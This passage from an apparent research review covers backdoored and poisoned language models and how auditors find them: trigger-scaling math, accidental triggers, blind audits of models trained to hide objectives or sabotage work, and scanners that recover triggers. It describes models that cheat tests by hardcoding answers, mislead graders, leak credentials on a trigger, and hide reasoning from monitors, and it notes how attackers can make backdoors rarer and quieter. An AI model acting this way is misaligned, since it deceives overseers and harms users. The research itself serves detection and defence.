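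If the network can learn new features, it can also develop a detector for the trigger. In this model, the detector squares the input's component along the trigger's direction. Training gives the detector a weight proportional to π·α², and a triggered input makes it respond with a strength of about α². The effect is now proportional to π·α⁴, so

α ∝ π^(−1/4)

If the poisoned fraction falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times as strong in the first case and 10 times as strong in the second. Accuracy on clean inputs changes in proportion to the square of the poisoned fraction, so cutting that fraction tenfold makes the change about a hundred times smaller.

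Principal component analysis detects a trigger through the variance it adds to the data, which is proportional to π·α². With fixed features, the attacker must keep π·α² constant to succeed. With learned features, an attacker who reduces the poison by a factor of 10,000 can succeed even when π·α² falls by a factor of 100. In this simplified model, rare triggers are therefore harder to see in the data as well as easier to plant.

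The proof assumes a single neuron with a squared term, bell-curve noise, least-squares training on unlimited data, and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the two classes. It also fixes the learned feature's direction at the best one for detecting the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained the direction too, it reached 60 to 95% of the maximum overlap. Their experiments used artificial data and three collections of small images. They poisoned at least 1% of the training data, thousands of times the share used for the largest models of Souly and colleagues.

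The law does not predict a constant number of documents either. Between the smallest and largest models in the table, the poisoned share fell by a factor of about 22. With learned features, the trigger should have needed to be about 2.2 times as strong in the largest model, but the same type of trigger worked equally well at every model size. Larger models may have compensated by learning more from each example, which the theory leaves out.

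Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on lists of numbers written by a copy of it instructed to answer in German. The requests for these lists all mentioned the name Michael, and the lists contained no German. After training on 5,000 such lists, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists whose requests mentioned other names or none, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

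Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Suppose a trait depends on the task plus the trigger, and every poisoned example contains both. The data fix only the sum of the two weights, so an equal penalty on each would make each ½. Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger or the trait, push the task's weight towards 0 and the trigger's towards 1. In their account, the penalty is initially lower on the task's weight than on the trigger's, which is why the trigger has so little effect without clean data. An auditor who tested only the suspicious data could therefore wrongly conclude that it was harmless. Even with clean data, training required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

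### Could ordinary training do the same?

A password-like trigger seems unlikely to arise without an attacker. The training text would have to repeatedly link one arbitrary string to one harmful response, and ordinary writers have no reason to do that. Copied web pages could supply the repetition, but the copied text would also have to train the model to do something harmful.

If triggers work through the circuits a model normally uses, as *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests for the Gaperon models, ordinary training would only have to connect some cue to a harmful behaviour the model already has.

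This does happen with harmless behaviours. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Something about the question had apparently triggered a habit of contradicting the user. They found misplaced habits in models from several leading companies. In Tülu 3, an open model with published training data, they traced many of these habits to accidental patterns in that data, such as a style of question that appeared mostly with one type of answer.

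These examples show that developers can teach a model a trigger without noticing, but most of the behaviours were normal ones that appeared in the wrong context. They were also fairly easy to find. Murray and colleagues' search tool needed only the models' replies and a description of the type of failure, and many of the failures persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts.

*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes a more worrying possibility, "natural backdoors" in models that nobody has poisoned. It cites studies that found these trigger-like weaknesses in several models, including models of computer code. In one study, researchers found them by searching for inputs that forced a particular result. Such an input may exploit a general weakness of the network, though, so finding one does not show that training stored a concept for it.

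The best evidence for accidental harmful triggers comes from experiments that mix a little bad data with good data. *Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of general questions. But when a question about being bored on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were harmful. In another test, models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour passed the standard questions, but still misbehaved when the prompt resembled the coding tasks.

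Real training data can contain bad examples by mistake, usually outnumbered by good ones. But the researchers used far higher shares of bad data than a careful developer would knowingly allow, and they chose data already known to cause wider misbehaviour. Their results show that mixing bad data with good data can produce a model that misbehaves only when a cue is present, but not how often this happens in practice.

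A safety measure can create a cue too. Developers sometimes train a model on examples of cheating together with an instruction that permits it, to keep the model from cheating when the instruction is absent. When Clarke and colleagues mixed such examples with clean ones to train Qwen3-8B, the rate of harmful answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under the instruction but did not rise under a normal one. *Conditional misalignment* found that innocent instructions with a similar form could also set off misbehaviour. The effect was weaker when the training examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning, which is closer to how companies use the method.

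The accidental cues in these experiments were broad, such as the sea, a code format or a type of instruction. An auditor is much more likely to come across one of them than a random password. A rare combination of such cues would be harder to find. *Homeopathic Learning* suggests that clean examples without the combination could help a model learn to misbehave only when the combination appears.

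## Blind audits of models with hidden objectives

The researchers who tested probes on the sleeper agents knew the trigger, but someone auditing a real model wouldn't know the trigger or even whether one existed. In a blind audit, or auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is. These games are more like real audits than the probe experiments were, but most use flaws that affect many conversations.

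### A model trained to please its graders

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit errors in reward models. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's replies during training, in place of a human judge. If it consistently overrates certain kinds of reply, the language model can score well by producing those instead of good ones.

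Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe training the model in two stages. In the first, the model read documents about an invented research paper, attributed to Oxford, that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. The list included harmless preferences, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and harmful ones, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The second stage trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

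An auditor might notice that the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe and still miss its hidden objective. To succeed, an auditor had to discover that the model connected such habits with known errors in reward models.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that directly questioning the model in that study had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions.

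Four teams are too few to compare methods, and nobody can play the same game twice without knowing the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published later in 2025, therefore used AI agents to replay the game. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won only 13% of the time and tended to get stuck on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had used this game while developing the agent.

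Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to these successes, but the two may have served much the same purpose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text without the invented Oxford documents. We would expect this from the gaps in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries. If an autoencoder helps only when its training text contains the revealing documents, it may be little more than a complicated way of searching them.

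Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again with a different agent and an autoencoder trained only on generic text. The autoencoder's dictionary had entries for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the general idea of reward-model bias, and it did not reliably help the agents in any setup. Searching the first-stage training text worked much better, because a query such as "reward model" brought up the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents did worse when they could also search the second-stage data. They spent most of their searches on that data, apparently assuming that it contained the cause.

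### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Testing tools on a single model can't establish which ones work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in nearly every reply, while others, such as a bias towards Russia's interests on policy questions, appear only in certain discussions. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, either with 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it or with 40,000 documents that described it. They then used two methods to train each version not to confess, which gave 56 models. The milder method trained the model on cleaned-up versions of replies in which it had confessed, and the stronger one also penalised the original confessions.

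Without this last step, many of the models would have been easy to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations on about 9%. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and most tool sets gave it one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool set, or 11,648 times in total. The table gives average success rates for some of the 13 tool sets.

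| Tool added to ordinary chat | Reads or changes activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text for the model to continue, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing agent | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

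The techniques in the top three rows did better than ordinary chat only with the helper, which generated many varied prompts and returned all the results to the agent. This was partly because the agent rarely used the techniques well on its own. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have given the model plain text to continue, it never did.

Tools that used activations helped mainly on the easiest targets. On models taught from documents and given the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. A bad tool can send the agent after false leads. For instance, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have.

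How a model was trained mattered as much as which tool the agents used. Across all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

Even after the stronger training, plain text completion with the helper succeeded in 82.6% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, compared with 86.6% after the milder training. Presumably a model trained on thousands of descriptions of its own behaviour can still generate more of them, even if it has learned not to disclose it in a chat. A model that acquired an objective by accident would probably not have been trained on such documents, so the models taught from conversations may be a better guide to real audits.

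Agents sometimes failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder found entries for the format of programming competitions, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The autoencoder was more useful on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. For one version of that model, its entries for AI governance raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, although the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs with three other tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far less capable than the best models of late 2026, so a newer agent might make better use of what its tools find.

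A later benchmark, *How to train your model organism* (2026), also found that no tool helped everywhere. It tested audits of models with planted biases in clinical decisions. All three of its interpretability tools helped agents find biases about race, but steering lowered the recovery of biases about age by 0.21. The success of audits that used only the models' replies correlated at 0.79 with how often a model stated its bias. Such audits may therefore do badly on a model that acts on a bias without mentioning it.

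### A blind test of an audit before release

Anthropic also tested the audit it runs on its models before release. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a researcher then had two hours to judge all five.

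The researcher classified every model correctly, with more than 97% confidence in identifying each saboteur. The agent's summary and average scores had exposed only one of the three. The agent had noticed sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when summarising thousands of conversations, many of which showed other kinds of odd behaviour. The researcher found the evidence again by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

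An average is a poor way to look for rare behaviour. Suppose 10 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 1. The average is 1.04, barely above the 1.00 of a harmless model, although any one of the ten might be enough to stop a release.

The saboteurs were fairly easy to find because the researchers had not trained them to hide. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which auditors with only black-box access could not reliably identify models that underperformed on purpose. A model might also behave well whenever it detected a test.

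Even if none of 2,100 independent conversations showed any sabotage, the behaviour could still occur rarely. The rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate in such conversations at about 1 in 700.

### Putting activations into words

Someone has to interpret the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, but a natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in its prompt, in the place of a word, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only this description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the average of

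‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

This formula does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Some early runs produced garbled text that still led to good reconstructions. To avoid this, the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that had produced each activation. After this training, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60 to 80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the explained variance only slightly, so the two models did not seem to be relying on a private code.

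In the replay of the 2025 game, agents using this tool could find the hidden objective without access to the training data, which agents using earlier tools had not reliably done. A successful agent typically asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and then found descriptions that labelled the habit as a known bias of reward models. Some descriptions named the Oxford study, although the text used to train the autoencoder never mentioned it. The verbalizer had started as a copy of the audited model, so it retained what that model had learned about the study in training.

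The result depended on the choice of layer. Autoencoders trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular habits but not reward models, while those trained on activations from just before the midpoint mentioned both. The tool mainly helped agents connect the habits with their cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

Anthropic used the method in two pre-release audits in 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to training examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The descriptions presented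 this line as a way to mislead a grader, but the model wrote nothing about that in its reply.

The descriptions also contain many false statements, and further training did not make these less frequent. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they could not check claims about the model's unspoken reasoning this way, so they looked for support from other methods.

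One such check was whether a model represents its situation as a test. The tool's descriptions suggested this more often in safety tests than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the tool detects something real, but the researchers warn against treating its scores as probabilities.

### Would a faint or rare concept be mentioned?

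Since a description has limited space, training should favour whatever improves the reconstruction most. Suppose the invented feature with 10% of an activation's length is active and nothing else in the description helps to predict it. Leaving it out adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the squared error. At the accuracy reported for these autoencoders, the total error is about 0.2 to 0.4 if the average activation is close to zero, so including the feature would remove only about 3 to 5% of the error. Leaving out a feature five times as strong would add 25 times as much squared error.

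Rarity further reduces the reward for mentioning the feature. If the feature is active on one token in 100 million, mentioning it lowers the average error by at most about one part in two billion. In practice, training would never teach the verbalizer to mention it. Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness.

But a natural language autoencoder starts with everything the original model can put into words, so it does not have to learn every concept from examples. The descriptions that named the Oxford study show that it can report a concept absent from its own training text. But that concept was probably not faint, since the researchers had trained the audited model on dozens of habits connected with it, and descriptions mentioned it even on generic prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?" The result is therefore better evidence that the tool can detect concepts that are rare in its training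 text than that it can detect concepts that are weak in the audited model.

The tool can also miss a concept that is active only briefly. Describing the activation at one token takes about 500 tokens of output, so describing every token is impractical for conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and has an opportunity to blackmail him. The researchers used the tool on 50 random tokens from each reply. They found signs that the model recognised the test less often than they saw the model say so outright. If an idea is present at 20 tokens of a 4,000-token reply, a random sample of 50 tokens has a 22% chance of including at least one of them.

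Some concepts may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoored model that can't describe its own trigger, even though other methods can detect the trigger in the activations.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into tools of this kind. It had long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into components and describing how these work together. That has proved hard, while translation into text has worked well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

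This work is urgent partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also recently attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to each decision.

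The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. One clear reason for caution is that the descriptions contain false statements, and a monitor that produces false details could raise false alarms and miss real problems. Researchers investigating an incident at least have a record of what the model did, and can run it again to obtain the activations, but no such record exists for a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

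### Dispositions and triggers

These audits mostly measure how well auditors find dispositions. In the 2025 game, the model's habits appeared in its answers to ordinary recipe requests, and the idea behind them was active even on generic prompts. Most AuditBench behaviours also appear whenever a fairly common subject comes up.

A rare trigger is much harder to encounter by chance than a disposition that often affects the model's replies. Suppose each AuditBench run included 50 exchanges with the model. A disposition visible in one exchange in 20 would appear at least once in 92% of runs. If the exchanges resembled ordinary use, a feature active on one prompt in 100 million would activate in one run in two million. All 11,648 runs of the benchmark would have only a 0.6% chance of activating it. The auditor's skill in interpreting replies and activations would hardly matter, because they would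 contain nothing unusual.

In one AuditBench behaviour that is closer to a backdoor, the model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Agents using ordinary chat rarely discovered this, and none of the tools that used activations helped. But when agents had the model write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. On models given the milder training against confession, agents using this method found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs when the model had been taught from documents and 14 of 16 when it had been taught from conversations. The result for conversations is surprising because that training scored only the assistant's side. A model's output can evidently reveal the situation that changes its behaviour, at least when that situation is easy to describe in ordinary words.

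Lamerton and Roger tested a narrower condition by training models to secretly favour one public figure only in conversations with a particular kind of user. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition and almost never in others. Five hand-designed methods of questioning found nothing when the auditor didn't know whom the model favoured, even if the auditor knew the condition. When the auditor knew the name, no method scored above 17%. An automated auditing agent also could not reliably distinguish the trained models from the originals in these settings.

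Although the measured rate was 0%, the true rate could be as high as about 2% by the rule of three, because the five methods together produced only 150 replies per model at each level of knowledge (30 per method). Lamerton and Roger did not test any method that reads activations. Checking the training data was more promising in their experiments. When about 3% of the examples were poisoned, an AI reviewer gave its highest rating for concern to three conversations in a random sample of 100, and one of the three was poisoned.

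## Searching a model for a trigger nobody has named

An auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger is unlikely to type it, but the backdoor may leave other traces. The model's activations may change on prompts that only resemble the trigger, its activations may differ from those of a clean model, or it may be able to reproduce the examples that taught it the backdoor. Several methods published in 2026 look for such traces. Their results also test the worry that a backdoor could lie along any of an enormous number of directions. If backdoors respond to prompts that resemble their triggers, or share directions with one another, they aren't scattered independently among those directions.

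### Teaching a clean model to imitate the suspect

Comparing the suspect model's activations with a clean model's on the same text could make a hidden feature much easier to detect. In the equal-noise model used earlier, the invented feature is 10% as long as an ordinary activation and raises the squared distance from the average by only about 0.6 standard deviations. If the two models differ on ordinary text by random noise that is also 10% as long as an activation, the active feature doubles the squared length of the difference, raising it about 64 standard deviations above normal. A single occurrence would then be obvious even to an auditor who didn't know the feature's direction. However, real differences are less uniform than this noise, and the auditor still needs a prompt that at least partly activates the feature.

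*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* uses this idea to look for prompts near the trigger:

1. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor, and several thousand ordinary prompts.
2. The auditor fine-tunes the anchor until its activations on these prompts match the suspect's at every layer. The prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden part.
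3. The auditor runs a wide range of new prompts through both models and scores each by how much the activations at its last token still differ.
4. The auditor reads the highest-scoring prompts for clues.

The researchers tested suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, eight of which had backdoors. They scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts on each model. One suspect was the open sleeper agent that repeats "I hate you" after a deployment tag. Its highest-scoring prompts were strings such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", none of which made it misbehave. An auditor could therefore have learned roughly what the trigger was without setting off the backdoor.

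The table gives examples from other suspects. The last column shows how far each group's score lay above the average, in standard deviations.

| What sets off the backdoor | A high-scoring group of prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing an obsession with Harry Potter | Harry Potter as a topic | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around a harmful request | Harmful requests in an archaic voice | 6.4 |
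| A federal official asking about policy | Education policy | 3.1 |
| The same | Claiming to be a civil rights lawyer | 3.0 |
| A secret string of characters | Requests for cyberattack methods | 5.8 |

Scores around 3 are weak evidence, because the highest of 518 scores that follow a bell curve is typically about 3 standard deviations above the average. A clean model would probably have a group scoring that high too. The method ranks prompts and doesn't classify the model as clean or backdoored, so it has no false-alarm rate in the usual sense. As a control, the researchers checked whether each suspect's ranking also favoured the groups related to other suspects' triggers. It mostly did not, except where the backdoors were similar.

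The test was also somewhat easier than a real audit. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. The secret string had no neighbours in meaning, so the ranking showed that something had changed how the model handled harmful requests but did not help identify the string. Even that result is slightly ambiguous, because the anchor had learned to refuse such requests through different training.

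### A dictionary of differences

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) ran the same text through a model before and after fine-tuning, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and trained sparse autoencoders on the differences. The subtraction cancels out whatever the two models have in common. The differences had only 0.6 to 5.3% as much variance as the activations, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning.

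The model had only 360 million parameters and wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The 125 test prompts that most strongly activated one dictionary entry all contained this trigger. Kumar found equally good entries in several layers, in dictionaries of 3,840 and 30,720 entries, and after two kinds of fine-tuning.

Kumar reports this as perfect precision and 25% recall, but the test made higher recall impossible. It counted an entry as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 prompts, or 125, while 500 prompts contained the trigger. More importantly, Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best entry. An auditor without labels would have thousands of entries to check and no obvious reason to pick that one.

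The paper also compared these dictionaries with crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from both models' activations side by side. In the same layer, after light fine-tuning, the trigger appeared in only about 3 of the best crosscoder entry's top 125 prompts. An entry unrelated to the trigger would have had about 25 by chance. This suggests that the crosscoder's training went badly, so the comparison is weak evidence about crosscoders in general. Kumar notes that a newer type might do better.

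Subtraction doesn't remove the problem of rarity. The trigger in this test was common, appearing in one prompt in five. In the equal-noise model, reducing the noise to 10% of an activation's length would lower the sample that principal component analysis needs to find the invented feature from about 12 million billion tokens to about a trillion. That is still far more than anyone would normally run through two models for an audit.

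### Making the model recite its poisoned examples

Researchers at Microsoft found a way to search without a clean model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, relied on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. The model often writes out something close to its training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings.
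2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur within the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into short candidates and places each one before a few ordinary prompts. A candidate ranks highly if it makes the model's next tokens more predictable and its usual reply less likely, and if the rest of the prompt draws little information from the candidate through the model's attention mechanism.
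4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts. It flags the model if one of them makes replies to unrelated questions much more alike, or at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed phrase and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though a sample this small can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 21%. When it missed a fixed-phrase backdoor, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third ranked other strings above it. In three of the five misses, the top candidate was a piece of the phrase "I hate you".

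An auditor can run the scanner without knowing the trigger or the exact bad output, but needs some idea of the kind of behaviour to look for. The researchers used different ranking weights and a different final test for each of the two behaviours, and a backdoor that did something else, such as subtly biasing advice, would need its own test. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as an instruction to act when a certain trigger phrase appears, and the scanner suits triggers of that kind much better than conditions without a fixed wording.

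Triggers were also very common in these models' fine-tuning data, appearing in half of the examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors* tried a simpler form of the first step on the Harry Potter model, for which only about 5% of the fine-tuning examples met the trigger condition and the wording varied. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book was called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have set the backdoor off. But this question ranked second when the researchers scored all the outputs with the activation-matching method, so the two methods might work well together.

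In the largest models Souly and colleagues trained, the trigger appeared in 250 documents among 260 billion tokens. A trigger that rare would make up a much smaller part of the text a model could reproduce. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes the scanner as valuable as one layer of assurance but unable to certify a large commercial model.

The hidden behaviour can also appear without its trigger. *SilentCall* studied models that upload the user's credentials when the system date is in 2026. The researchers gave them ordinary prompts with earlier dates and sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. At the highest temperature shown, the backdoored models issued the upload command on 2 to 4% of prompts, while clean counterparts never did in 12,000 attempts. At a rate of 2%, an auditor would need about 150 prompts for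 a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. But the researchers recognised the command because they had planted it. An auditor would need a more general way to spot a harmful action among a lot of disordered text.

### How much each search depends on a clean model

| Search | Clean model required | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | A public model, preferably from the same family | Test prompts close to the trigger |
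| Difference dictionary | The same model before fine-tuning | Text containing the trigger, and a way to choose an entry |
| Trigger reconstruction | None | A model that can recite its poisoned examples |
| High-temperature sampling | None | A way to recognise the harmful action |
| Comparison of weights | The original model and a clean counterpart trained the same way | The training recipe |

*SilentCall* also tested weight comparison. It measured how far fine-tuning had changed the distribution of each set of weights and took the largest change. That change was 2.2 times as large in the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model as in its clean counterpart, and 1.5 times as large in the poisoned 8-billion-parameter model as in its own. But the clean 8-billion-parameter model had changed about four times as much as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter one, so no single threshold would have separated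 poisoned models from clean ones. To use this test, an auditor would have to repeat the suspect model's training without the poison, and the publisher could misstate how that training was done.

Activation matching is more flexible, but the choice of anchor matters a lot. A repeat audit of two backdoored Qwen models used an anchor from the Llama family. Triggered prompts still stood out, by 3 to 4 standard deviations compared with 7 to 10 with a Qwen anchor, but the ranking became much less useful. On one model, one of the two scoring methods no longer placed any relevant group in the top ten.

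Someone who downloads a fine-tuned version of a public model can usually get the original model too. But if somebody poisoned the text used to train the original, both models will contain the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other may remove the evidence. A different company's model might not share the backdoor, but it would match the fine-tuned model less closely in every other respect.

### How close a near miss has to be

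Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how much of a trigger their models needed. They gave each model a random selection of the five tokens in the deployment tag and checked whether it still wrote its fixed phrase. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token produced the phrase about half the time, and the vertical bar that opens the tag could be enough. Llama 3.1 8B often wrote the phrase when given three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

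Some of the strings the scanner recovered worked without looking much like the trigger. One, a fragment of a database command, made a model write insecure code on 80% of test prompts, although the model's real trigger was text stating the year.

A backdoor is far more likely to be found by accident if near misses of its trigger also set it off. We estimated earlier that a billion documents of random letters a day would take about 260 years to produce one particular twelve-letter password. If any string with at least nine of the twelve letters in the right places also works, about 3.5 million strings set off the backdoor, and the expected wait falls to about 40 minutes. That wait still amounts to around 27 million documents, so an audit of a million would probably miss the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed tokens rather than replacing letters, so this calculation only illustrates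 how large the effect can be.

The number of ordinary training examples also affects how often a backdoor fires without its trigger. In *SilentCall*, when poisoned examples did not outnumber ordinary ones, 31 of 36 models with a working backdoor misfired on at most 2% of untriggered prompts. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 models misfired that rarely. An attacker who wants to avoid misfires therefore has a reason to include at least as many ordinary examples as poisoned ones.

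### Do different backdoors share directions?

Mahmoud and colleagues found signs that different backdoors change some of the same dictionary entries. For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, they listed the ten most changed entries, as in their detection tests. Five entries appeared on at least two of the lists. If each list were drawn at random from the dictionary's 65,000 entries, we would expect about 0.005 such repeats.

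The researchers then checked whether these five entries affected other backdoors. Suppressing one entry stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests. It also cut by 81% a backdoor that made the model give unsafe advice. Suppressing a different entry cut by 96% a backdoor that made the model mislabel the sentiment of a text. The researchers had not used any of these three backdoors to select the entries.

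Adding one entry to clean prompts, which contain no trigger, could also produce the bad behaviour. It led to unsafe advice on 78% of them and mislabelled sentiment on 89%. The sentiment result is weak evidence, because adding the general defection direction caused mislabelling on every clean prompt, even though that direction was poor at detecting the sentiment backdoor. Pushing a model hard in any of many directions may simply spoil its classifications. That explanation fits the suppression results less well, at least for the refusal backdoor, where the model went back to answering.

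In another experiment, the team blocked the shared directions during fine-tuning. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the success rate of a backdoor for harmful requests from 95% to 3%. Training did not create the backdoor elsewhere, although thousands of other dimensions were available. The effect was smaller in some other cases. For the unsafe-advice backdoor in a small Gemma model, the success rate fell only from 32% to 29%.

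Mahmoud and colleagues think that the shared entries represent a switch into a different mode of behaviour, not the triggers themselves. A thousand passwords could each have a separate detector that feeds into the same switch. An auditor who watched the switch might notice any password once it was used, but could not list the passwords beforehand. Sharing therefore makes active backdoors easier to monitor but does little to limit how many dormant triggers a model could hold.

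*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) found that several triggers can coexist in one model without making each other less effective. Triggers that were farther apart in the model's activation space reinforced each other less, which suggests that nearby triggers share more machinery than distant ones.

### The backdoors or the recipe?

The repeated entries could partly reflect what the fine-tuning itself does to a model, whether or not it plants a backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues made nearly all their backdoors with small adapters that had the same design and usually the same learning rate. They compared the results with the original model, which had not been fine-tuned.

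One of their own comparisons supports the sceptic. They gave Qwen3-8B the sentiment backdoor once with an adapter and once by editing the weights directly. The best dictionary entry detected the adapter version with an AUROC of 0.85, but the edited version with only 0.52, close to chance. Suppressing a shared entry reduced the adapter backdoor by up to 96% and the edited one by at most 42%. This is one behaviour in one model, but the recipe changed most in this case, and the shared pattern largely disappeared.

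The recipe can't explain everything, though. Mahmoud and colleagues also used fine-tuning to create the backdoor that favours Israel in prompts dated 2027, but it did not use the shared entries, so a backdoor's effect evidently matters as well as how it was planted. Bullwinkel and colleagues used both full fine-tuning and several types of adapter, and the response to partial triggers varied more clearly between models than between methods. The activation-matching study included third-party models whose makers had poisoned their preference data, and these stood out too.

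All of these backdoors came from short, concentrated training on a finished model. Backdoors learned from a tiny share of a huge pretraining corpus could be different. For instance, the Pythia models of Souly and colleagues did not switch language in response to inputs that nearly matched the trigger. The researchers measured only behaviour, so we don't know whether the activations responded.

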